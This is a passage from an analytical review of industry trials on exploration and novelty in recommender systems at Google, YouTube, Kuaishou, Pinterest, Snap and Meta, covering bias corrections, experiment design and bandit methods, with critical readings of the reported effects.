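*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that gives an LLM a long watch history, sorted into groups, whereas the lookup table used only two clusters at a time. The LLM writes a short description of each interest and suggests three related but new interests for each one. On every request, the system picks one known interest and one new interest at random and looks for videos that match them.

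The engineers chose random picks partly to counteract what they call the production system's "severe recency bias". Random selection can bring back an old interest that the regular system has stopped recommending videos about. The description of the bias comes from people who work on the system, but they don't report how they measured it.

The trial ran for more than 30 days on a platform with billions of users. Watch time rose by 0.04%, the number of active users by 0.03% and the number of topics people engaged with by 0.04%. For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.04% is about a second and a half. An average viewer would not notice the difference, but it can matter to a company of this size. Most of the gain in satisfied watch time came from casual users.

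Wang and colleagues conclude that the system turned chance discoveries into lasting interests. The number of people with several lasting topics rose by 0.03%. But topics and watch time rose by the same percentage, so people may have covered slightly more topics because they watched slightly more. The trial also introduced the known and new interests together, so the overall figures don't show the effect of each.

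In the study's new system, viewers saw videos from the new interests 41% less often than videos from the known ones, but were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. The engineers infer that the later ranking stage scores unfamiliar videos too low. It may instead have let through only the most promising ones, in which case showing more would lower the average watch rate. To distinguish these explanations, Google would need to show viewers a random sample of the videos that the ranking stage rejected.

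Even with their higher success rate, the new interests produced about a third fewer watches in total (0.59 × 1.136 ≈ 0.67). Better suggestions at the candidate stage can have only a limited effect if the ranking model still favours what the viewer already watches.

### YouTube's correction for familiar channels

YouTube has changed that later stage directly. In *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people tend to give higher ratings to what they know. A model that learns from those ratings gives familiar videos higher scores, so viewers see more of them.

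The correction divides a video's predicted rating by the average predicted rating at the same level of familiarity:

corrected score = s / E[s | b]

Here s is the predicted rating for this viewer and video, and b describes how familiar the viewer is with this kind of video, such as how many videos they have watched from the channel and how recently. E[s | b] is the average of s over all viewer-video pairs with the same b.

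For example, suppose a video from a familiar channel has a predicted rating of 0.80, and the average for equally familiar videos is 0.75. Its corrected score is 0.80/0.75, or 1.07. A video from an unfamiliar channel has a predicted rating of 0.50 against an average of 0.40 for equally unfamiliar videos, so its corrected score is 1.25. The unfamiliar video now ranks higher because its rating exceeds its group's average by a larger percentage. An average video from an unfamiliar channel, with a rating of 0.40, would score 1.00 and stay below the familiar one.

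To estimate the averages, YouTube can sort cases into groups by familiarity and average the ratings in each, or train a small neural network to predict the average from several measures at once. The network had stronger effects in live tests. The corrected score replaces the original in the final ranking formula, and everything else stays the same. Engineers had previously used fixed boosts for unfamiliar videos, but these didn't adapt when people's behaviour changed.

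The method treats the whole difference in average ratings as bias, but part of it must reflect real preference, because people return to channels they like. In the example, the viewer's expected rating is still 0.80 for the familiar video and 0.50 for the unfamiliar one. Putting the unfamiliar video first makes sense only if it brings a later benefit, such as a new favourite channel, or if the original prediction overstated the viewer's enjoyment of the familiar one.

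Ren and colleagues compared the correction with four alternatives in live A/B tests. Two rearranged the recommended list to give less popular items more exposure. A third used a formula to penalise popular videos, and the fourth used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal signals so that engineers can weaken those linked to popularity.

| Change from the existing system | Familiar share of watch time (points) | Novel share of watch time (points) | Total watch time |
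|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging by user | −0.08 | +0.10 | 0.00% |
| Rearranging by item | −0.22 | +0.18 | +0.02% |
| Popularity penalty | −0.41 | +0.31 | +0.02% |
| Sparse autoencoder | −0.35 | +0.86 | +0.03% |
| Familiarity correction | −0.63 | +0.83 | +0.05% |

With the correction, about 30 seconds of each hour's viewing moved to novel videos, and total watch time hardly changed. The sparse autoencoder raised the share of novel videos slightly more but reduced viewing of familiar videos less.

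The familiarity correction's row contains an error. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values around an estimate, so it should contain the estimate, but none of the four intervals in this row does. The interval printed for the −0.63 is −0.04 to +0.06, for the +0.83 it is −0.08 to +0.10, and for the +0.05% it is −0.02% to +0.03%. The figure for exposure of emerging creators, +0.03%, also lies outside its interval. If the intervals are right and the estimates wrong, the trial found no clear effect on any of the four measures, but if the intervals have the right width and the wrong position, all four effects are statistically significant. A real shift seems likely, because the paper's charts also show a fall in familiar viewing and a rise in novel viewing, and YouTube launched the correction. The size of the shift is uncertain.

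"Novel" here means new to the viewer within a 14-day window, so it can include something they watched a month ago. The study measured familiarity with channels as well as types of video, but did not count how many subjects people watched, so some viewers may have swapped a familiar chess channel for an unfamiliar one. This would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that new channels alone did not increase enjoyment. The paper's abstract mentions stable short-term satisfaction, but the results give no figure for it.

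### Learning from random videos on Kuaishou

Kuaishou explores in the textbook sense, to collect better training data. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent experiment in its main system. On a small fraction of requests, the system picks one video at random from the entire candidate pool and inserts it at a random place in the feed. The viewer's past behaviour doesn't affect the choice, so reactions to these videos are free of the selection bias in ordinary logs.

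Reactions to the random videos are far too few to train a full recommender. Kuaishou therefore uses two models, one trained on ordinary logs and one on the random videos. The second also receives what the first has learned about viewers and videos. During training, whenever the first model predicts a reaction more accurately, the system trains the second to match it more closely. Only the second model's predictions determine the final ranking.

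A test on music ratings shows why the pull matters. Each score below is roughly the chance that a model ranks a song a person likes above one they don't.

| | Songs people chose themselves | Randomly chosen songs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model only | 0.657 | 0.646 |
| Second model, without the pull | 0.629 | 0.683 |
| Second model, with the pull | 0.654 | 0.684 |

Without it, the second model judged songs outside people's usual choices better but served their known tastes worse. Adding it preserved all of that gain and let the model serve known tastes almost as well as the ordinary model did.

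The live trial used 10% of Kuaishou's traffic. Before it began, the engineers ran both groups on the same system for a week to check that they behaved alike.

| Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | +0.069% | +0.01% to +0.13% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.029% | +0.005% to +0.055% |
| Interests per viewer | +0.097% | +0.01% to +0.18% |
| Concentration on few categories | −0.083% | −0.15% to −0.02% |
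| Videos completed | +0.277% | +0.11% to +0.45% |
| Watch time | +0.075% | −0.06% to +0.20% |

A category counts as an interest if the viewer responded well to it often enough over seven days. If the average viewer had ten interests, a rise of 0.097% would add about one interest per hundred viewers. Variety and retention both improved, with no sign of lost watch time, but the changes are tiny and some of the intervals come close to zero.

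The random videos are a permanent part of the production system, so viewers in both groups presumably saw them. If so, the trial measures the value of learning from the resulting data but not the harm of showing viewers random videos. Kuaishou keeps the share of random videos very small to limit that harm.

Zhang and colleagues justify their work with a chart showing that people with more interests are more likely to keep using the app. As with generalists on Spotify, this could be because keen users both explore more and stay longer. The randomised trial is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the extra interests caused the extra retention, because the new model also increased the number of videos people finished.

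### Interests that people state or search for

*CLEAR* (2026) reports a seven-day Instagram trial of a new way to choose among interests that users had stated in words. The existing system stopped looking for videos about an interest once the interest reached a certain age. The new system reserved some places for recently stated interests and gave the rest to the interests whose videos the user had gone longest without seeing.

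The share of active interests for which people watched a matching video for at least three seconds rose by 8.34%. Much of this rise is expected, because a system that rotates through interests will cover more of them than one that drops the older ones. Watching for three seconds is also weak evidence of enjoyment. But the method gives older interests another chance without requiring the platform to guess what the person might like or the person to watch something first.

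On the Chinese shopping platform Dewu, an LLM suggested up to 16 new interests per person based on their searches over the past 30 days. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports a trial on 10% of users, in which novelty rose by 4.62% among the items people saw and by 4.85% among those they clicked. The similar increases suggest that people did not ignore the unfamiliar items. Measures of general activity rose by at most 0.3%.

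The Dewu engineers also found that once people responded to a new interest, the platform's other recommenders quickly began serving it. A small amount of exploration can therefore have a larger effect later, through ordinary exploitation. At Google, by contrast, the later ranking stage showed the exploratory videos less often, which gave viewers fewer chances to respond to them.

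## Platform trials of giving new and little-seen videos exposure

Kuaishou receives tens of millions of new videos a day, according to Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation*. These videos have no record yet, which engineers call the cold-start problem. Item exploration deals with this by showing the videos to some viewers as a trial. The disadvantages fall mostly on these first viewers, because many of the videos are poor or don't suit them. Most of the benefit goes to people who see the successful videos later, so the benefit is hard to measure.

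### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

Suppose a platform tests a feed that gives new videos more trial showings. In an ordinary A/B test, half the viewers get this feed and half get the old one, but both groups watch videos from the same catalogue. The new feed shows an unknown chess video to 500 people, and 300 of them finish it. The ranking model is trained on both groups' behaviour, so it soon recommends the video to the control group too. Those viewers get a good video without having sat through the new videos that turned out to be bad. The platform may conclude that exploration lowers engagement even if it has improved the feed for everybody.

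Small tests also give each new video too few trial showings. If a full launch would give each video 200, a test on 5% of viewers would give it only about ten.

In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su and colleagues at Google solve both problems by splitting viewers and videos together. For example, 5% of viewers and 5% of videos go into the test group, and a different 5% of each go into the control group. Viewers see only videos from their own group, so one group's discoveries can't help the other, and each new video in the test group gets its 200 showings again. All of a creator's videos usually go into the same group, since a hit can draw attention to the creator's other work.

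Exploration gives videos views by design, so view counts would be a poor measure of success. Google uses positive interactions instead. Once a video has collected a set number of them, it has "graduated", which means it loses its special treatment and must compete like any other. The "discoverable corpus" is the number of videos that pass a further threshold after graduating, such as 100 positive interactions within seven days.

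### Slots reserved for new videos

Su and colleagues used this design on one of the largest short-video platforms. The control group had the usual recommender, with no deliberate exploration. The test group's feed had some slots reserved for new and little-watched videos, and the usual recommender filled the rest.

| Positive interactions after graduating | Period | Increase in videos passing |
|---|---|---|
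| 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The increase levelled off at about 50% at the higher thresholds, whereas it should have shrunk towards zero if the extra videos had been mediocre. Among videos with at least 10,000 positive interactions, the spread from modest successes to huge hits also looked much the same in both groups. So the old system had apparently been missing videos with as much potential as the ones it found. However, the table's percentages have no confidence intervals, and the last one probably depends on very few videos. A platform that already explores would also gain less than one that doesn't.

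These figures show what happened to the videos, and viewers could be no better off. A related Google trial measured some of the effects on viewers. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, reserved a single slot for fresh videos for a month, again splitting viewers and videos together. Positive interactions with fresh videos rose by 2.52%, while total time on the platform fell by 0.12%, or about four seconds for someone who watches an hour a day. Because of the joint split, only the test group could watch the videos it had newly discovered, but any benefit from them had not yet made up for the lost viewing time.

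The way the slot is filled also limits how much it can broaden a viewer's interests. One model picks 50 fresh videos that match the viewer's watch history. A filter removes those that have already graduated, Thompson sampling cuts the rest to ten, and the main ranking model chooses one. The slots in the larger trial also held videos similar to what the viewer had watched. Neither trial reports how many topics people watched, so the doubling of successful videos is evidence of a change in the catalogue, and each viewer's range of topics may not have changed.

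### What splitting the catalogue does to the results

A joint split shrinks the catalogue for everyone in the test. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on viewing at Snap, Snapchat's parent company. They ran the same recommender in every group and varied only the share of creators whose new videos each group could see. Of two equally large groups of viewers, one had access to 70% of creators and the other to 10%. The second group spent 12.3% less time on new videos and finished 19.0% fewer of them. When the team cut both viewers and creators to 2%, the losses reached 29.8% and 41.8%. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

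The explanation is that a viewer sees only the best matches in the catalogue, and the best of a small set is usually worse than the best of a large one. If exceptional matches are rare but much better than the rest, the share of engagement lost is

L = 1 − p^(1/α)

Here p is the share of the catalogue that remains, and α describes how quickly exceptional matches thin out. For viewing time, Shen and colleagues estimated α at 14.9. Going from 70% of creators to 10% leaves one-seventh of the catalogue, for which the formula gives a loss of 12.2%. The formula doesn't include the total number of videos, so if it is right, the loss would be the same even on an enormous platform. But the data can't rule out other formulas in which the loss slowly shrinks as a platform grows, and this one predicted a loss of only 21% for the 2% group.

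In a real trial both groups have equally small catalogues, so most of the loss cancels out when engineers compare them. But the difference between the groups is still measured when good matches are scarcer than usual. Su and colleagues argue that keeping viewers and videos in proportion makes the trial's result match that of a full launch. Snap's results cast doubt on that, although they don't show whether the 119% figure is too high or too low.

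Pinterest rejected the joint split for three reasons, given in *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Dividing all of its catalogues across search and recommendations would cost too much, the results for users would apply only to a partial catalogue, and the smaller catalogue would hurt users and limit how many tests could run at once. Pinterest instead splits only its users and counts positive reactions to items it still knows little about. Some of the benefit can leak to the control group and make the measured gain too small, but the engineers found little sign of this.

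### Hiding part of the catalogue

To test whether viewers care that exploration produces more successful videos, Su and colleagues made the catalogue smaller. For four weeks, the system hid a random share of all videos from each viewer in the test groups. The hidden videos stayed the same for each viewer but differed between viewers, so no video vanished from the platform. To keep the number of candidates constant, the system fetched extra ones before removing any. If it was hiding 10%, a source that normally supplied 90 candidates would supply 100, and the system would remove about ten.

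The outcome was the number of people per day who had a satisfying experience, as predicted by a model of survey answers. This number fell in every test group, roughly in proportion to the change in the discoverable corpus, and kept falling over the four weeks. In a similar test by Snap, hiding 10% of the catalogue reduced viewing time by 1.2% (95% interval about 0.5% to 1.9%), while hiding 5% had no detectable effect.

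Su and colleagues infer from the effect of shrinking the discoverable catalogue that enlarging it would make viewers more satisfied. This is the weakest step in their argument, although small losses and gains should have effects of similar size. Under Snap's formula with α at 14.9, losing 10% of the catalogue reduces viewing time by 0.7%, and gaining 10% increases it by 0.6%. Doubling the catalogue would increase it by just under 5%.

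But that calculation assumes that the added videos are as good as the existing ones. Random hiding removes some videos the viewer would have loved, perhaps including the next part of a series they were following, while exploration adds videos that the system had passed over and that viewers wouldn't have missed because they didn't know about them. The similar spread of successes in the reserved-slot trial suggests that the added videos aren't much worse, although popularity is an imperfect guide to quality because recommenders amplify early success. Su and colleagues warn that the straight-line relationship may hold only within a certain range and that the benefit may level off.

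A Pinterest test comes closer to adding content. One group of users sees only items created before the test began. The other also sees newer items, but the system hides an equal number of items at random to keep both catalogues the same size. In 2025, access to new items raised successful shopping sessions by 18.5%. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that this was 5.3 times the gain for non-shopping sessions in North America, which implies a gain of about 3.5% for those sessions. New items are valuable even when they don't enlarge the catalogue. However, the test compares having new items with having none, and shoppers would find this season's coats useful even if Pinterest did no deliberate exploration.

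Four weeks is also a short time for measuring an effect on how many people use a platform. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, reports that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. The harm from hiding videos could therefore end up about twice as large as the effect measured in the test. Early effects can even reverse. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months.

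### The neural linear bandit

A reserved slot leaves the rest of the feed unchanged. Google also tried building exploration into the ranking itself, so that videos the model is less sure about get more exposure. This is difficult because a neural network normally gives a prediction without a measure of its reliability. Engineers can train several copies of a network and see how much they disagree, but this takes a lot of computation, and a method called the neural linear bandit takes less.

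For each pair of viewer and video, the last layer of the ranking network produces a list of 128 numbers, φ. The network's prediction is roughly a weighted sum of these numbers. As the network trains, the system also updates a table of numbers, known as the covariance matrix, that records which kinds of pairs it has already learned from:

M = εI + Σ φ_i φ_iᵀ

The sum covers all past examples i. I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tiny number that helps to keep the calculation stable. The variance of a new prediction is

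v = σ² φᵀ M⁻¹ φ

The variance v is small if the system has seen many similar pairs and large if it has seen few. σ² scales v and so controls how much the system explores. The system then draws a score for each video from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction, with variance v, and ranks the videos by these scores. This is Thompson sampling applied to a neural network. Computing M⁻¹ for every example would take too long, so Google does it once per training run.

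Here is an invented case with two numbers in φ instead of 128, σ² = 1, and ε small enough to ignore.

| | Chess video | Astronomy video |
|---|---|---|
| φ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Similar pairs seen before | 400 | 4 |
| Variance | 1/400 | 1/4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Predicted score | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A greedy system would always put the chess video first. With random draws, the astronomy video comes first 21% of the time. Suppose the system then collects data on 96 more pairs like the astronomy one, which cuts the standard deviation to 0.1. If the astronomy video's predicted score is still 0.2, it almost never comes first. If the score has risen to 0.8, the video comes first 96% of the time.

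The variance depends on the kind of pair, so a brand-new video can still get little exploration. A chess video uploaded a minute ago may have a φ close to (1, 0), and the system already has data on hundreds of similar pairs. In Google's data, the estimated uncertainty was higher for newer and less popular videos, but the correlations were modest (−0.35 with age and −0.26 with popularity). Pinterest has also used a simpler rule, which gives every item with the same number of showings the same bonus, α/√(1 + β × showings), where α and β are adjustable. On Pinterest's pages of related items, a version of the neural linear method increased engagement with fresh items by 5.8% more than the simple rule had. Pinterest still uses the simple rule in an earlier ranking stage because it is easier to understand.

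Su and colleagues tested the neural linear bandit for six weeks, using it to predict whether a viewer would finish a video. Positive interactions with fresh videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how recent the videos were. The number of satisfied daily users also rose. The number of topics each user responded to positively increased by 1.25%. If the average user responded to 20 topics, that would be one more topic for every four users.

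This was an ordinary A/B test in which both groups shared a catalogue and each had only 0.3% of traffic, so a larger catalogue can't explain why the test group was more satisfied. Su and colleagues suggest that people discovered new interests and that they like fresh videos on a short-video service. The rise in topics fits the first explanation, but it could also reflect more activity overall, and the paper doesn't report the change in total positive interactions.

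The team measured the effect on the catalogue in a separate test, using a joint split of 5% of viewers and videos. The number of videos that passed 100 positive interactions within seven days rose by 5.3%, and the number that passed 1,000 rose by 5.7%. Both increases were far smaller than those with reserved slots.

Another Google test measured only how exploration helps train the model. Google trained one model only on logs from a system that explored and another only on logs from its usual system, then used each to serve viewers without any exploration. Viewers were more satisfied with the first model, and its advantage kept growing over three months. Like Kuaishou's trial with random videos, the comparison leaves out what viewers lost while the system was collecting the data.

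### Finding the right first viewers

Newer systems try to waste fewer trial showings. Google now uses a filter on its short-video service that withholds a new video from viewers who seem a bad match. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, describe the rule. The system removes a video if

predicted satisfaction < μ − 2τ

where μ is the video's estimated satisfaction rate among all viewers so far and τ is the standard deviation of that estimate. Suppose the system starts with a uniform prior, and four of a video's first eight viewers were satisfied. Then μ is 0.5 and the cut-off is about 0.20, so a viewer with a predicted satisfaction of 0.35 can still see it. If 49 of 98 viewers were satisfied, μ is again 0.5, but the cut-off is now 0.40 and the same viewer won't get the video.

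In a live test with a joint split, the filter reduced exploratory showings by 20%, yet the number of videos that the main system could recommend grew by 10%. Viewers were more satisfied with the exploratory videos they saw. But the filter could hinder user exploration by withholding well-liked videos on subjects the viewer has never watched, because their predicted satisfaction may be low.

On its app Kwai, where creators upload over four million videos a day, Kuaishou chose viewers for each video instead of the usual videos for each viewer. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which looks for 200 suitable viewers for each upload and uses 2% of all showings to reach them. It first predicts who will open the app the next day. This step raised the share of chosen viewers who turned up from 49% to 82%. The system also stops assigning videos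 to anyone who already has ten. Before the engineers added this limit, some people were matched with more than 10,000 videos.

The first version increased the number of new videos reaching 1,000 showings by 11.7%, and four later versions each added a little more. Since the system arranges only 200 showings per video, the ordinary recommender must have supplied the rest. The old system already favoured new videos, so it was harder to improve on than the one Google compared its reserved slots with. The engineers aimed only to avoid lowering viewers' satisfaction, and they report that it did not fall.

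At Meta, a new video goes first to the creator's followers and then to people whose tastes resemble those of the followers who liked it. *SocRipple* (Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni, 2025) reports a two-week trial in which the share of recommendations going to videos less than a day old rose by 36%. Viewers engaged with these videos at the same rate as before, and Meta's main engagement measure rose by 0.22%. Few trials have greatly increased exposure for new videos and also raised overall engagement. Some of this exposure, though, was to followers, who already knew the creator.

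Early reactions to a new video can also be misleading. Kuaishou defines a new video as one at most 24 hours old with fewer than 50,000 views. More of these videos score high than low on measures of clickbait, and they appear more often near the end of a session, when tired viewers may swipe past something they would normally enjoy. To correct for this, Kuaishou finds established videos with similar content, predicts how the viewer would react to them, and adjusts the recorded reaction towards that prediction. In a five-day test, watch time and likes for new videos each rose by about 2.9%. The method assumes that people's tastes in content are stable, so it might remove the first sign of a new interest.

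Pinterest has made changes at every stage of its system since 2024. One of them addresses the ranking model's reliance on an item's past engagement, which new items lack. During training, Pinterest randomly hides these engagement figures so that the model learns more from the content. This resembles Pinterest's time mask, but it applies to the item's history instead of the user's. Hiding users' past engagement in the same way did not help. Pinterest's changes together contributed to a 350% increase in showings of fresh items.

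The neural linear bandit is the only system in this section with a figure for topics per viewer. The other systems first show a video to people who are likely to be interested in it. This makes trial showings more efficient, but also less likely to introduce viewers to subjects outside their usual ones.

### What creators gain

In the month-long Google trial, viewing of small creators' videos rose by 5.5%. Creators in the test group also uploaded more than those in the control group, and the difference tended to grow. In Su and colleagues' trial of reserved slots, the gap in successful videos also widened, partly because creators in the test group went on to make more of them. On Kwai, the number of creators who uploaded on a given day was 2.9% higher by the end of a 21-day trial.

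Snap's experiment shows the same response in reverse. Creators whose potential audience shrank from 70% of viewers to 10% received 32.1% less viewing time on their new videos and uploaded 2.4% less. When the split was 2%, viewing time fell by 46.3% and uploads by 3.6%. Over a couple of months, creators' response is small compared with the change in attention.

Early exposure might also affect how much effort creators put in. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) models newcomers who choose their effort before they know whether anyone will see their work. If they expect too few early showings for quality to matter, they put in less effort, and the platform gets worse videos. In the model, a slightly longer trial period can sometimes raise effort a lot, because it gives good work a real chance to stand out. None of the live trials measured effort, and an increase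 in uploads could just as easily mean more hastily made videos.

Creators also want different things from viewers than platforms usually optimise for. Creators on Kwai can see likes and comments but not watch time, so Kuaishou's system gives more weight to finding viewers who will like or comment. This may encourage newcomers to keep posting, but it gives less priority to viewers who would enjoy the whole video without reacting.

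Some of the gains for new creators come at the expense of established ones. In the month-long Google trial, total viewing fell slightly while viewing of small creators rose, so viewing of larger creators must have fallen. At Pinterest, the number of content providers whose share of engagement passed a set threshold rose by 99% between 2024 and 2025. This comparison had no control group, so changes in who uploaded and what they uploaded may explain part of the increase.
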